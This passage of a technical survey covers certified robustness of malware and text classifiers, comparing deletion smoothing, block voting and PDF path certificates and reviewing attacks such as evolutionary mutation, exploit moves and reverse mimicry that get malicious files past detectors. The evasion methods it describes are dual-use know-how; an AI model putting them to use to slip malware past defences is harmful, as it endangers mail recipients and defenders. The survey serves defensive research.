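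Huang and colleagues let the user group symbols into chunks and delete whole chunks. They did this with machine instructions, but a chunk could also be a root subtree, and the radius would then be a subtree distance. Suppose the exploit is in /OpenAction, and the base classifier calls a copy malicious exactly when /OpenAction survives. Then $\mu = 1 - p$, and the bound for one replaced subtree is $\mu - 1 + p = 0$. This correctly certifies nothing, since the replaced subtree may be the exploit. If the attacker only inserts $r$ new subtrees, the bound is $\mu p^r$. With $p = 0.5$, inserting one subtree of any size leaves at least 25% of the vote malicious, so a threshold of 20% would certify the file against that insertion. Enlarging an existing subtree counts as a replacement, so this guarantee is weaker than property B. A file with four root subtrees has only 16 possible copies, so one could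 compute the vote exactly.

### Text and longer inputs

Text is closer to the kind of input that RS-Del suits, because a person who edits a message usually changes words one by one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extend the method to more than two classes and delete words instead of bytes. If $\mu$ is the vote share of the winning class and $\mu_2$ that of the runner-up, $r$ edits can lower the first to $\mu - 1 + p^r$ and raise the second to $\mu_2 + 1 - p^r$. The label is safe while

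$$p^r \ge \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu}{2}.$$

The base classifier was RoBERTa, a language model trained further for each task. The paper compares CERT-ED with RanMASK, an earlier method that masks random words and certifies robustness only to substitutions.

| Task | Average words | RoBERTa alone (%) | RanMASK (%) | CERT-ED (%) | Median CERT-ED radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.84 | 93.91 | 93.33 | 2 |
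| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.47 | 86.87 | 88.26 | 2 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.02 | 97.65 | 97.81 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.16 | 97.91 | 98.28 | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.22 | 90.10 | 92.07 | 8 |

The deletion rate for the film reviews was 90%, as it was for spam, but the median radius was only two, against a ceiling of six. A review's verdict can depend on one "not", which most of the copies have lost. A certificate can even be undesirable for text like this. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a radius of one at "He likes cat" must get at least one of the other two sentences wrong.

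CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK in 38 of 50 attack tests. Its advantage was clearest against attacks that substitute words or change characters. Results were mixed for attacks that insert or delete words, which only CERT-ED can certify against.

A fixed deletion rate is wasteful when lengths vary. If the program deletes 90% of the words, a message of 30 words shrinks to three, while an article of 1,000 words keeps 100, many more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate depend on the length:

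$$p(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right),$$

so that long texts keep about $k$ words each. They choose $k$ to match the fixed rate at the average length. With a minimum rate of 90% and an average of 228 words, $k$ is 22. The article of 1,000 words then has a rate of 97.8%, and the ceiling for substitutions rises from six words to 31.

The earlier proof fails here because an insertion changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. The remnants of the common part then have different distributions in the two texts, with longer remnants becoming rarer. The new proof covers the worst case, in which the base classifier's correct answers fall on the remnants whose probability drops the most. The resulting bound depends only on the two lengths and the size of the common part. The program tries every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions for $r = 0, 1, 2$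 and so on, until one combination fails. A variant, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into bins by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each bin.

On four text tasks, the adaptive versions increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by 0 to 2 points. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each additional word of radius multiplies the number of texts by $10^6$ to $10^7$, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more words.

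### One run instead of two thousand

All these methods run the base classifier thousands of times per input, which is a lot of computation for a mail server. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the vote with a simpler test, such as whether the classifier's top score exceeds a cutoff. It uses unlabelled inputs to set the cutoff so that the test approves at most 5% of inputs whose label an attacker has flipped. This limit holds on average over future inputs, not for each one, so the result is weaker than the certificates described so far.

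The smoothing bound enters when they choose the cutoff. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker who can move an image by a Euclidean distance $r$, an average error of $\alpha$ under attack requires an error on clean inputs of at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\alpha = 5\%$, $r = 0.14$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 2.7%. With these settings on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of the images with 1,950 runs each, on top of 50 runs to choose the label. The cheap test certified 56.11% with one run each, and its error rate was 2.29%. If the expensive vote handled the images that the cheap test had rejected, the share rose to 72.35%, with 779 runs per image on average.

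The averaged guarantee is a poor fit for malware. Only 0.3% of the documents in the university traffic described earlier were malicious, so an attacker could get all of them past the detector and the average rate of wrong approvals would still be far below 5%. Setting the cutoff on malicious files alone would help, but only against attackers whose starting files resemble the ones used to set it.

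Deletion smoothing adds another difficulty. Even if the test never errs on clean files, the bound derived above allows an error of $1 - p^r$ after $r$ insertions. This error passes 5% at the second insertion for $p = 0.97$ and at the eleventh for $p = 0.995$. The full vote at $p = 0.995$ can certify 138 inserted bytes, so avoiding its computation would lose most of the radius.

### Voting over blocks of a program

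Some detectors avoid random sampling by cutting a program into blocks and classifying each one. *DRSM* (Saha et al., 2024) does this with MalConv and reports only a marginal loss of accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De) Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, 2024) tests a similar design on four network architectures. There are few enough blocks to classify them all, so the certificate is exact, like those of the deletion ensembles for PDF files.

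Each block that an attacker changes can move one vote from malicious to benign, which shortens the lead by two. If 75 of 100 blocks look malicious and 25 look benign, the lead of 50 survives any change to 24 blocks. With 512-byte blocks, the attacker can overwrite any continuous stretch of 11,777 bytes without changing the verdict, since such a stretch touches at most 24 blocks. But the guarantee doesn't cover 25 single-byte changes in 25 different blocks, although RS-Del would at a radius of 137. Insertions add blocks, and here appending 50 benign-looking blocks to the file would produce a tie. An insertion in the middle also pushes later bytes into different blocks. Gibert adds a preprocessing step so that the certificate can cover inserted as well as overwritten and appended content.

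Huang and colleagues object that few published attacks are confined to one continuous stretch and that many could break a guarantee of this kind. Saha et al. tested nine attacks, including some that the guarantee doesn't cover, and found their detector robust "to some extent".

### Smoothing the features instead of the file

CertRob, the PDF detector by Gao and Yan, smooths the list of features. Giri and colleagues describe it as a combination of randomized smoothing, constraints on how features may change, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by contribution. It is meant to defend against attackers who alter real files as well as those who alter feature lists. Their description includes no radius, accuracy or false positive rate, so it is unclear whether CertRob can certify pasted pages. If its region only limits the number of changed path features, pasted pages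 could exceed that limit, as they exceed any small limit on flips.

Giri and colleagues' own method, from April 2026, works on 2,381 numerical features of Windows programs in groups of about 50. For each copy, a program sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ to 10% of the remaining features. Boosted trees classify 50 copies. From the vote, Giri and colleagues compute a lower confidence bound $p_{\text{low}}$ on the majority's share and then a radius

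$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{low}}).$$

In their example, 90 of 100 copies look malicious, $p_{\text{low}}$ is 0.78, and $R$ is 0.23 in Euclidean distance.

This formula is valid when every feature receives the noise, and here most don't. Suppose the base classifier calls a file malicious if one particular feature is at least 5, and the file has exactly 5. The feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies, has noise added in 8% and is set to zero in 20%. About 76% of the copies are then classified as malicious, and for 38 votes out of 50 the formula gives a small positive radius. If an attacker lowers the feature to 4.999, only about 4% of the copies are classified as malicious. The radius can be wrong, so the "mathematical guarantee" that Giri and colleagues claim does not follow from the formula.

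Their experiments provide an ERA, not a VRA. They altered malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code without changing what it does. The unsmoothed classifier still caught 99.80% of the altered files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The gap widened when they also disturbed the features. With 10% of the feature groups disturbed, the unsmoothed classifier caught 94.77% and the smoothed one 99.86%. With 40% disturbed, they caught 84.14% and 99.60%. However, the smoothed classifier had trained on disturbances of that kind, and the disturbed features may not match any working program.

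### What a radius means in a file

The certified sizes above are in different units. The table translates typical ones into edits that someone could make.

| Guarantee | Example size | An edit it covers | An edit it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del on bytes | 137 bytes | Overwriting a short text string in a program | Appending a kilobyte of harmless text |
| CERT-ED | 6 words | Rewording six words of a spam message | Pasting a paragraph into it |
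| Block voting | 24 of 100 blocks | Replacing one stretch of 11,777 bytes | Changing one byte in each of 25 blocks |
| Bracketed tree | 10 node edits | Adding /Metadata with nine children | Adding 300 pages |
| Property B | 1 root subtree | Adding 12,188 objects under /Root/Pages | Adding one entry under each of two root keys |

The radius of 0.23 in Giri and colleagues' example is hard to translate into an actual change in the input. If a feature is a whole-number count that hasn't been rescaled, the smallest possible change is 1, more than four times the radius.

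Bytes are an awkward unit for PDF files too. A bare page takes roughly 70 bytes, including its entry in the cross-reference table, so a radius of 137 would cover one new page but not two. Most PDF streams are also compressed, so changing a single character of a script can alter many of the bytes that follow. Merely saving the file with a different compression setting may exceed the radius without changing anything a PDF reader would show or run.

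## Do certified classifiers hold up against attackers outside the guarantee?

A certificate that covers edits to one root subtree gives no guarantee against an attacker who edits three, but Chen and colleagues argue that it should still make the attack harder. Most attacks on PDF detectors search for a series of insertions and deletions, using the classifier's response to each edit to choose the next. If no single edit gets past the classifier, the search has to find a combination that does. Chen and colleagues tested this with five attacks that are not restricted by the robustness properties.

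Two of the five attacks, a gradient attack and a mixed-integer attack, work in feature space, changing the ones and zeros that the classifier receives without producing a file. The other three are realizable attacks, which produce PDF files. A sandbox (an isolated computer that opens a file and records what it does) then checks that the files still do harm.

### Attacks on the feature list

The gradient attacker uses the network's weights to decide which paths to add or remove, in any subtree, for up to 200,000 steps.

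| Network | ERA after 200,000 steps (%) | Feature changes needed to evade it on every file |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 19 |
| Robust A | 0 | 36 |
| Robust A+B+E | 0 | 68 |
| Robust D | 0.03 | not reached |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 0.32 | not reached |
| Robust A+B | 7.38 | not reached |

The paper's abstract presents the last row as a gain of 7 points in robust accuracy, which is hard to accept because an attacker who may change any feature can turn a malicious file's list into the list of some harmless document. The true robust accuracy is therefore zero for every classifier that calls at least one list benign. The search got stuck on the 252 files that Robust A+B still caught, and it got stuck early, since the ERA stopped falling after 60 steps. Insertions alone, within 41 subtrees, had already fooled the same network on every file.

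The number of changes needed for evasion is a better guide, and by that measure certified training helped. Evading Robust A+B+E on every file took 68 changes, compared with 19 for the baseline. Both figures are upper limits, because a greedy search doesn't necessarily find the fewest changes that would work.

Monotone tree classifiers have no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues attacked them with a mixed-integer program. The program has a variable for every question and every leaf in the trees, and the solver searches for the benign-looking list of features that differs from the original in the fewest entries. The attack succeeded on all 3,416 malicious test files. With ten trees, two deletions were enough for 10% of the files, and six changes were enough for all of them. With 100 or more trees, 15 or fewer changes were enough for every file.

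At 15 changes, the gradient attack left Robust A+B with an ERA of 10.54%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that Robust A+B is the more robust of the two models. But the comparison favours the network, because the solver used on the other model finds the smallest possible number of changes and the gradient attack doesn't. A fair test would run an exact search on the network too.

### Most evasive lists do not survive as files

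Chen and colleagues then turned 495 of the evasive lists for each classifier back into PDF files, removing an object for each path that had disappeared and inserting one for each path that had appeared. They measured the ERA on the lists, on the rebuilt files, and on the rebuilt files with the added condition that the sandbox still finds them malicious.

| Classifier | Feature lists (%) | Rebuilt files (%) | Rebuilt files that must still do harm (%) |
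|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 28.48 | 98.78 |
| Robust C | 0 | 5.86 | 74.55 |
| Robust A+B | 7.38 | 99.80 | 100 |
| Robust A+B+E | 0 | 40.61 | 87.88 |
| Average of 13 neural networks | 0.62 | 35.23 | 94.25 |
| Average of 4 monotone classifiers | 0 | 8.18 | 100 |

The ERA rises in the middle column because a rebuilt file doesn't have exactly the features the attack targeted. It rises again in the last column because the attack often removes the exploit, and a harmless file that the classifier classifies as benign is not an evasion. The solver always removed the exploit when attacking the monotone classifiers.

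The 94.25% average mostly reflects how often a careless attack destroys its own payload, so it is weak evidence of robustness. The baseline, which has no insertion certificates, misclassified only six of the 495 files, while Robust A+B+E misclassified 60. A realizable attack later fooled the same baseline on every file tested.

### Evolving files that still work

The stronger test is an evolutionary attack based on an existing program, EvadeML. It starts from a working malicious PDF and makes 48 variants by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, using material from benign PDFs. The attack discards variants that no longer do harm when run in the sandbox, then uses the classifier's scores to choose which of the rest to develop further. The attacker sees the scores but not the classifier's weights. Chen and colleagues improved the search and ran it on 495 malicious test files whose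 network activity their sandbox could detect.

The attack eventually evaded four of the classifiers on every file. A mutation here is one deletion, insertion or replacement.

| Classifier | Fewest feature changes for any file | Feature changes for all files | Mutations for all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49 | 133 | 2 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
| Ensemble A+B | 134 | 300 | 7 |
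| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

One mutation was enough to evade the baseline on all but 0.4% of the files. With 15 mutations, 63% of the files evaded Robust A+B. This supports the argument that removing the easy single edits lengthens the search. The mutation counts are the better evidence, since one pasted subtree can flip hundreds of features. Ensemble A+B also has high certified figures for single insertions and deletions, but it was evaded after seven mutations. Chen and colleagues link the difference to property C (deletions within two subtrees), for which the ensemble's VRA is only 7.43%.

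The extra mutations take computer time. Evading each classifier took between three days and two weeks on a desktop machine with 32 virtual computers, an average of at most about 41 minutes per file.

The same attack made little progress against the monotone classifier and Robust A+B+E. It found that deletions lowered the score, but it sometimes deleted the exploit. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote adaptive versions that take the defence into account:

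- Against the monotone classifier with 100 trees, the attack could also move the exploit to another place in the file from which it would still run. A single move evaded the classifier on about 70% of the files, and ten feature changes were enough for all of them.
- Against Robust A+B, the attack spread its edits over more root subtrees. The median number of mutations fell from 11 to 8, though the median number of feature changes rose from 228 to 289.
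- Against Robust A+B+E, the attack combined the two methods. After three weeks the ERA was 44%, and the search had stalled.

The monotone classifier has a VRA of 99% for insertions anywhere in the file, yet it was the easiest of the three to evade, because a move includes a deletion, which its guarantee doesn't cover. Robust A+B+E has a lower VRA for insertions but also covers deletions, and it withstood the attack longest. Its 44% is only an upper bound, and Chen and colleagues expect that a better search would evade it fully.

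### Hiding a payload in a harmless file

None of the five properties covers reverse mimicry, in which an attacker injects a payload into a benign document. To test this attack, Chen and colleagues injected the suspicious objects from their malware into a benign PDF and kept the 250 resulting files that still did harm.

| Classifier | Files still detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, Adv Retrain A+B, Ensemble A+B, Robust A+B | 0 |
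| Monotone, 100 trees | 48.8 |
| Robust A+B+E | 50.8 |

Robust A+B, the network behind the paper's headline figures, missed every file. Robust A+B+E beat the monotone classifier by 2 points, or five files out of 250, too few to show which is better.

The results for these two classifiers are probably due to what the attack copies from the original malware. If a combined file contained every path of that malware, it would lie inside the region for property E around it, and a certified network would have to flag it. But the attack copies only the suspicious objects, so some of the original paths are missing and the guarantee does not apply. Chen and colleagues used a single benign file as the host, and a different host might change the figures considerably.

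### When does robustness in feature space carry over?

Chen and colleagues treat feature-space attacks as no less important than realizable ones, arguing that robustness to feature-space attacks can extend to realizable ones. They cite *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* by Tong, Li and colleagues, whose experiments support the claim, but with a condition that matters for PDF paths.

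Tong and colleagues hardened several PDF detectors by retraining. They attacked the current classifier, added the successful evasions to the training data, trained again, and repeated this until few or no new evasions appeared. In one version the attacker was EvadeML, working on real files. In the other it was a feature-space attack that starts from the malware's features $x_M$ and looks for a list $x$ that minimises

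$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2,$$

where $f$ is the malicious score and $\lambda$ sets how much each change costs. They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files and counted how many it failed to turn into evasions.

| Detector | No retraining (%) | Retrained on feature-space attack (%) | Retrained on EvadeML (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural paths, 2013 version | 16 | 62 | 96 |
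| Structural paths, Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate-style features, real-valued | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate-style features, reduced to yes/no | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Feature-space training was therefore enough for detectors based on a file's contents, but it left a large gap for detectors based on paths, which Chen and colleagues use as features.

The remedy was to identify conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the exploit. Tong and colleagues deleted each object of a malicious file in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the file still did harm, the object's path was not conserved. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a benign file and tested again. Because results could differ between files, they left a path off the common list if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in. Seven of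 Hidost's 961 features made the list, including /OpenAction/JS, /Names/JavaScript and /Pages.

Statistical methods could not find the features that exploits need. /Pages, for instance, occurs in practically every PDF, so it hardly helps to separate malicious files from benign ones, but the exploit often needs it. Some of the features that best separate the two, such as whether the file names an author, only reflect how little effort attackers had made.

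Retraining on the feature-space attack also worked for the path-based detectors when Tong and colleagues barred the attack from changing the conserved features. The resulting classifiers withstood several other realizable attacks, even ones that got around the conserved features, which Tong and colleagues found surprising and did not fully explain. Classifiers retrained on EvadeML could fail badly against attacks they had not seen.

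The certified regions could also keep the conserved paths fixed at 1. This would remove from property A's boxes many harmless files that have lost their exploit, which might reduce false alarms. But it would also exclude moves, because a path counts as conserved if changing it alone breaks the exploit, and a move changes two paths at once and may leave the exploit working.

### A classifier that reads the object graph

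In their detector, Liu and colleagues completely replace structural paths with an object reference graph, which represents a PDF as objects connected by references. Analysts draw compiled programs in a similar way, as blocks of code connected by jumps.

A parser first rewrites each object as short lines with four fields. The line

```
1-0, /OpenAction/JS, ref, 5-0
```

records that object 1 has an /OpenAction entry whose script is in object 5. A language model called BERT then turns each object into a list of 512 numbers. Liu and colleagues trained it on PDF files with two exercises: filling in hidden words, and guessing whether one object refers to another. The words it sees combine the key with the type of value, such as JS with "reference". The values themselves are left out, so the model learns where a script sits and what surrounds it, but not what the script does.

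The final part is a graph neural network with two layers. In each layer, every object $v$ updates its list of numbers $h_v$ using the lists of the objects $\mathcal{N}(v)$ it is connected to:

$$h_v \leftarrow \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u\Big),$$

where MLP is a small neural network and $\epsilon$ is a learned number. After two rounds, each object's numbers reflect its neighbours and their neighbours, and the network combines them into one verdict for the file.

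Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on Contagio and compared it with the published models of Chen and colleagues (Robust A+B+E) and Tong and colleagues. They also tested all the models, without retraining, on a newer set of about 21,000 malicious and 24,000 benign files. The benign files include forms, books, bills and test documents.

| Classifier | FPR on Contagio (%) | Reverse mimicry files detected (%) | FPR on newer files (%) | Newer malware detected (%) |
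|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89 | over 50 | 25.28 | 97.04 |
| Tong and colleagues | 4.96 | over 50 | 12.59 | 97.31 |
| Object graph, BERT trained on 20,000 files | 0.11 | 42 | 8.60 | 97.82 |
| Object graph, BERT trained on 65,000 files | 0.07 | 100 | 4.77 | 98.14 |
| Object graph, OpenAI's general text model | 0.01 | 32 | 3.58 | 98.33 |

The paper's claim of 100% robustness at a false positive rate of 0.07% comes from the fourth row. The language model in that row was trained on 65,000 files from Contagio and the newer test set, so its training data included many of the test documents, though without their labels. When it was trained on 20,000 files from Contagio alone, detection under reverse mimicry dropped to 42%, below both earlier classifiers. The better result may come from the greater variety of documents, as Liu and colleagues believe, or partly from training on the test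 documents. Training the language model on a third collection would distinguish these explanations.

The result depends on the graph. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with an average over all the objects' numbers, detection under reverse mimicry fell from 100% to zero, although accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed. This is probably because two malicious objects in a document with 500 others barely move the average.

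Reverse mimicry was the only attack in the paper that produced working files. It doesn't use the classifier's answers, so it tests the detector against one fixed trick. The other attacks changed the graph or the objects' numbers directly. With up to 1,000 changes allowed, a gradient attack left 98% of files correctly classified and a genetic search left 99%. Similar attacks on the path features left Robust A+B+E with 0% under the gradient attack and 81% under the genetic search, and the classifier of Tong and colleagues with 94% and 71%. Flipping a path feature and adding an edge to a graph are different operations, so these figures don't show which detector is harder to evade.

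Liu and colleagues did not run a search like EvadeML, which adapts to the classifier and checks its files in a sandbox. This matters because in the earlier experiments, the uncertified baseline correctly classified 98.78% of the rebuilt files but none after the evolutionary attack.

The choice between the two approaches depends on the attacker and on the mail. On the university traffic described earlier, the Contagio rates would mean about 70 false alarms for the graph classifier and 1,884 for Robust A+B+E. The graph classifier is clearly better if attackers send the same files to everyone and never test them against this particular detector. If an attacker can query the detector repeatedly, Robust A+B+E has a proof that 99% of the Contagio malware withstands any insertion within one subtree, however long the attacker searches. The graph classifier has no such proof and has not been tested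 against a determined searcher. This comparison leaves out Robust A+B, which has a lower false positive rate of 0.56% but missed every reverse mimicry file in Chen's own test.

### Old malware and newer documents

Nearly all the evidence on certified PDF classifiers comes from Contagio, a collection published between 2011 and 2013. The sandbox in Chen and colleagues' experiments ran Windows XP and Adobe Reader 8.1.1 because the old exploits work on those versions. The evolutionary attack results apply to malware that still runs in that sandbox and contacts a network.

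On the newer files, Robust A+B+E still detected 97.04% of malware, down from 99.97%, but its false positive rate rose from 1.89% to 25.28%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to benign documents changing faster than malicious ones. Certification may also contribute, because a modern interactive form with scripts may well contain all the paths of a small, old exploit, and property E then forces a false alarm. But the newer benign files differ from Contagio's in source as well as age, and they include collections made for testing PDF software, so 25% is not a reliable estimate of the false positive rate on ordinary mail.

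Even the graph classifier's false positive rate of 4.77% would be too high in practice. On the university traffic, the classifier would raise about 4,750 false alarms and 291 correct ones, so about one alarm in 17 would be real.

The newer malware also lowers the maximum possible VRA. A file counts towards VRA only if the classifier classifies the unaltered file correctly, so the VRA of Robust A+B+E on the newer malware cannot exceed 97.04% for any property. The actual VRA is unknown because Liu and colleagues measured detection, which needs no verifier.

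*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger re-evaluation that covers Windows programs instead of PDF files. The team trained 30 detectors on the same programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs from 2019 to 2022. Most of the detectors are certifiable, using smoothing or block voting. The team also attacked the detectors with edits ranging from a few bytes to megabytes of inserted content. The robustness score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how much altered malware a detector still catches as the edits grow. The other two columns give the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most malware and raises few false alarms.

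| Detector | F1 at release | F1 on 2019–2022 programs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on hand-designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn (network on raw bytes) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn with random byte deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn with voting over blocks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| MalConv (network on raw bytes) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| MalConv with random byte deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
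| MalConv with voting over blocks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Certifiable versions of these two networks caught less of the altered malware than the ordinary versions. Block voting helped two weaker networks, raising one robustness score from 0.01 to 0.19 and the other from 0.06 to 0.15. These results don't contradict the certificates, because most of the attacks insert far more bytes than any certificate for byte deletion covers. But they give less reason to expect that a detector with a small guarantee will also resist larger edits. Huang and colleagues, also using MalConv, had found deletion smoothing the most resistant defence against four of six attacks, so the answer seems to depend on the choice of attacks.

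In the benchmark, the certifiable detectors were too slow to attack directly, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files made to fool other detectors, which probably makes them look more robust than they are. But the ordinary detectors had their thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, while the certifiable ones kept a simple majority vote, and this may explain part of the difference in detection.

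### Files that the parser cannot read

A certificate about trees assumes that the input has been parsed into a tree. Liu and colleagues ran seven parsers on their two collections, about 65,000 files in all, and counted how often each parser stopped before the end of a file.

| Parser | Files it failed on |
|---|---|
| borb | 5,971 |
| pdfrw | 4,640 |
| pdfminer | 937 |
| Poppler | 632 |
| QPDF | 592 |
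| MuPDF | 238 |
| Poir (Liu and colleagues' own) | 0 |

Chen and colleagues' parser was a version of pdfrw modified to handle malformed malware, and it had only 61 failures. The standard version failed on about 7% of the files in the larger test. Poppler, which Hidost's extractor relies on, failed on about 1%.

Poir avoids failures by repairing files. It adds missing closing brackets to strings, creates an empty object when a reference points to a missing one, and scans the whole file for objects when the cross-reference table is wrong. These repairs are guesses about what a PDF reader would do, and different readers recover from damage in different ways. Zero failures therefore means that Poir always produced a tree, which may differ from the one the victim's reader builds.

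Names can also cause a mismatch, because the PDF standard allows more than one spelling of the same name. A feature extractor that doesn't convert the spellings to a common form will miss a path that contains a respelled name. Tong and colleagues used this to attack a reimplementation of PDFRate. The exploit still works, but the classifier receives a different feature list, and a proof about feature lists doesn't connect that list to the original.

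A defender also has to decide what to do with files that no parser can read. Letting them through would allow attackers to easily bypass any certificate by damaging a file on purpose. Blocking such files would cause a false alarm for every harmless document that is too damaged to parse.

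## Does the approach work for program code, web pages and graphs?

Compilers turn source code into trees, and browsers do the same with web pages. Classifiers are used on both, for instance to find copied code or fake login pages, and some people want to fool them. As with PDF files, researchers have to specify which edits a classifier should withstand, then prove or test that those edits don't change its answer. The methods below for sentences and graphs come with proofs, while the work on code and web pages tests classifiers by attacking them.

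### Program code

The abstract syntax tree of a program has constructs such as loops and conditions at its inner nodes, and names and constants at its leaves. Many edits to this tree don't change what the program does, such as writing `0 < x` for `x > 0`, renaming a variable, or adding a line that never runs. A region built from such edits contains only programs that behave like the original, so the right answer is the same for all of them. This isn't true of the PDF edits, because a box around a malicious PDF also contains harmless and broken files.

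Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, measure distance by the number of rewrites. They use eight kinds, including adding dead code, inserting a print statement, renaming a parameter, and wrapping a method in a block that catches errors. An attacker with a budget of $k$ looks for the sequence $q$ of $k$ rewrites that makes the model's loss on program $x$ as large as possible:

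$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(y, f_\theta(q(x))).$$

The search is hard even for $k = 1$, because many rewrites need a parameter. Renaming the $n$ arguments of a function, for example, allows about $|V|^n$ choices, where $|V|$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore apply the rewrites with the new names left blank, then use the model's gradient to choose the names that most increase its loss.

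Both models predicted a method's name from its body. One read the code as a sequence of tokens, and the other, code2seq, sampled paths through the syntax tree. In one example, code2seq correctly named a Java method indexOfTarget, but predicted "search" after someone added logging statements. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on two of the four data sets, before and after an attack with one rewrite.

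| Model and language | Ordinary training | Under attack | Adversarial training | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Java | 32.3 | 17.2 | 37.8 | 32.8 |
| Tree paths, Java | 39.2 | 19.6 | 40.6 | 27.5 |
| Tokens, Python | 28.9 | 16.2 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| Tree paths, Python | 37.4 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

Robust training lowered accuracy for PDF files, but for program code it mostly raised the ordinary score too, probably because the rewrites worked as additional training data. Training against one rewrite also helped against five, an attack that reduced the score of the ordinary token model for Java to 9.8 and that of the adversarially trained one to 29.7. There are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of five rewrites per program, so the attack tried only a random sample of them.

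The model that reads tree paths gained much less from the training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because one rewrite changes several paths at once. Like an ERA, these figures are only upper limits on robustness.

### Clone detectors in 2026

Later detectors that read syntax trees remain fragile. A clone detector decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, collected 51 kinds of rewrite and applied them together to the second program of each test pair. To check that the rewrites kept the programs' behaviour, they ran 1,165 programs from two collections of contest solutions before and after rewriting and found no difference in output.

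The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, of the four detectors that read syntax trees, before and after rewriting. BigCloneBench contains Java methods from software projects, Google Code Jam contains Java contest solutions, and OJClone contains contest solutions in C.

| Detector | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 95.89 → 88.64 | 92.99 → 28.76 | 97.21 → 73.75 |
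| xASTNN | 96.56 → 88.63 | 92.93 → 15.68 | 99.25 → 90.35 |
| DSFM | 96.50 → 53.47 | 97.31 → 7.57 | 99.60 → 84.72 |
| MRT-OAST | 76.65 → 38.57 | 100.00 → 14.61 | not tested |

The results depend on the data. xASTNN did fairly well on OJClone. The BigCloneBench scores for ASTNN and xASTNN are misleading, although they look just as good. After the code was rewritten, both detectors labelled more than 98% of the unrelated pairs as clones. About four fifths of the pairs in that test are clones, so a program that always answered "clone" would also have scored about 88.6%.

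Xu and colleagues chose the rewrites without looking at the detectors' answers, so these losses come from ordinary variation in code. An attacker who searched for damaging rewrites could probably cause larger losses. But they didn't retrain the detectors on rewritten code, which might have reduced the losses, as it helped the models that predict method names. Two of the detectors, xASTNN and DSFM, are Xu and colleagues' earlier work.

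The number of edits was again a poor predictor of the damage. On Google Code Jam, Xu and colleagues inserted either harmless computations or branches that never run. Both types of insertion took about 118 edits per program and made it about 4.35 times as long, but the median loss was 70 points for the computations and 48 for the branches. Reordering independent statements or operands had little effect.

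Some rewrites can be made harmless without proving anything about the network. If a preprocessing step renames every local variable to v1, v2 and so on, in order of appearance, then renaming a local variable in the original code cannot change the answer, because the classifier receives the same input. The model loses whatever it could learn from the names, and each kind of rewrite needs its own normal form. No program can reduce all code with the same behaviour to one form, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable.

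### Proving every variant of a sentence

A verifier can cover all the possible results of each rewrite if they can be listed. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) does this for sentences with a method called ARC. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each word. The last state determines the label.

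An ARC user writes rules and sets how many times each may apply. For example, one rule may delete "to" or "the" at most once, and another may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" at most once. The phrase "to the movie" then has nine variants. A long review with more rules can have billions of variants, but many of them begin with the same words, so the network passes through the same states while reading those words.

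Dynamic programming exploits this. For deletions alone, let $H_{j,d}$ be the set of states the network can reach after the first $j$ words of the original, with exactly $d$ of them deleted. Either word $j$ stays, or it is a stop word (a common word like "the") and goes:

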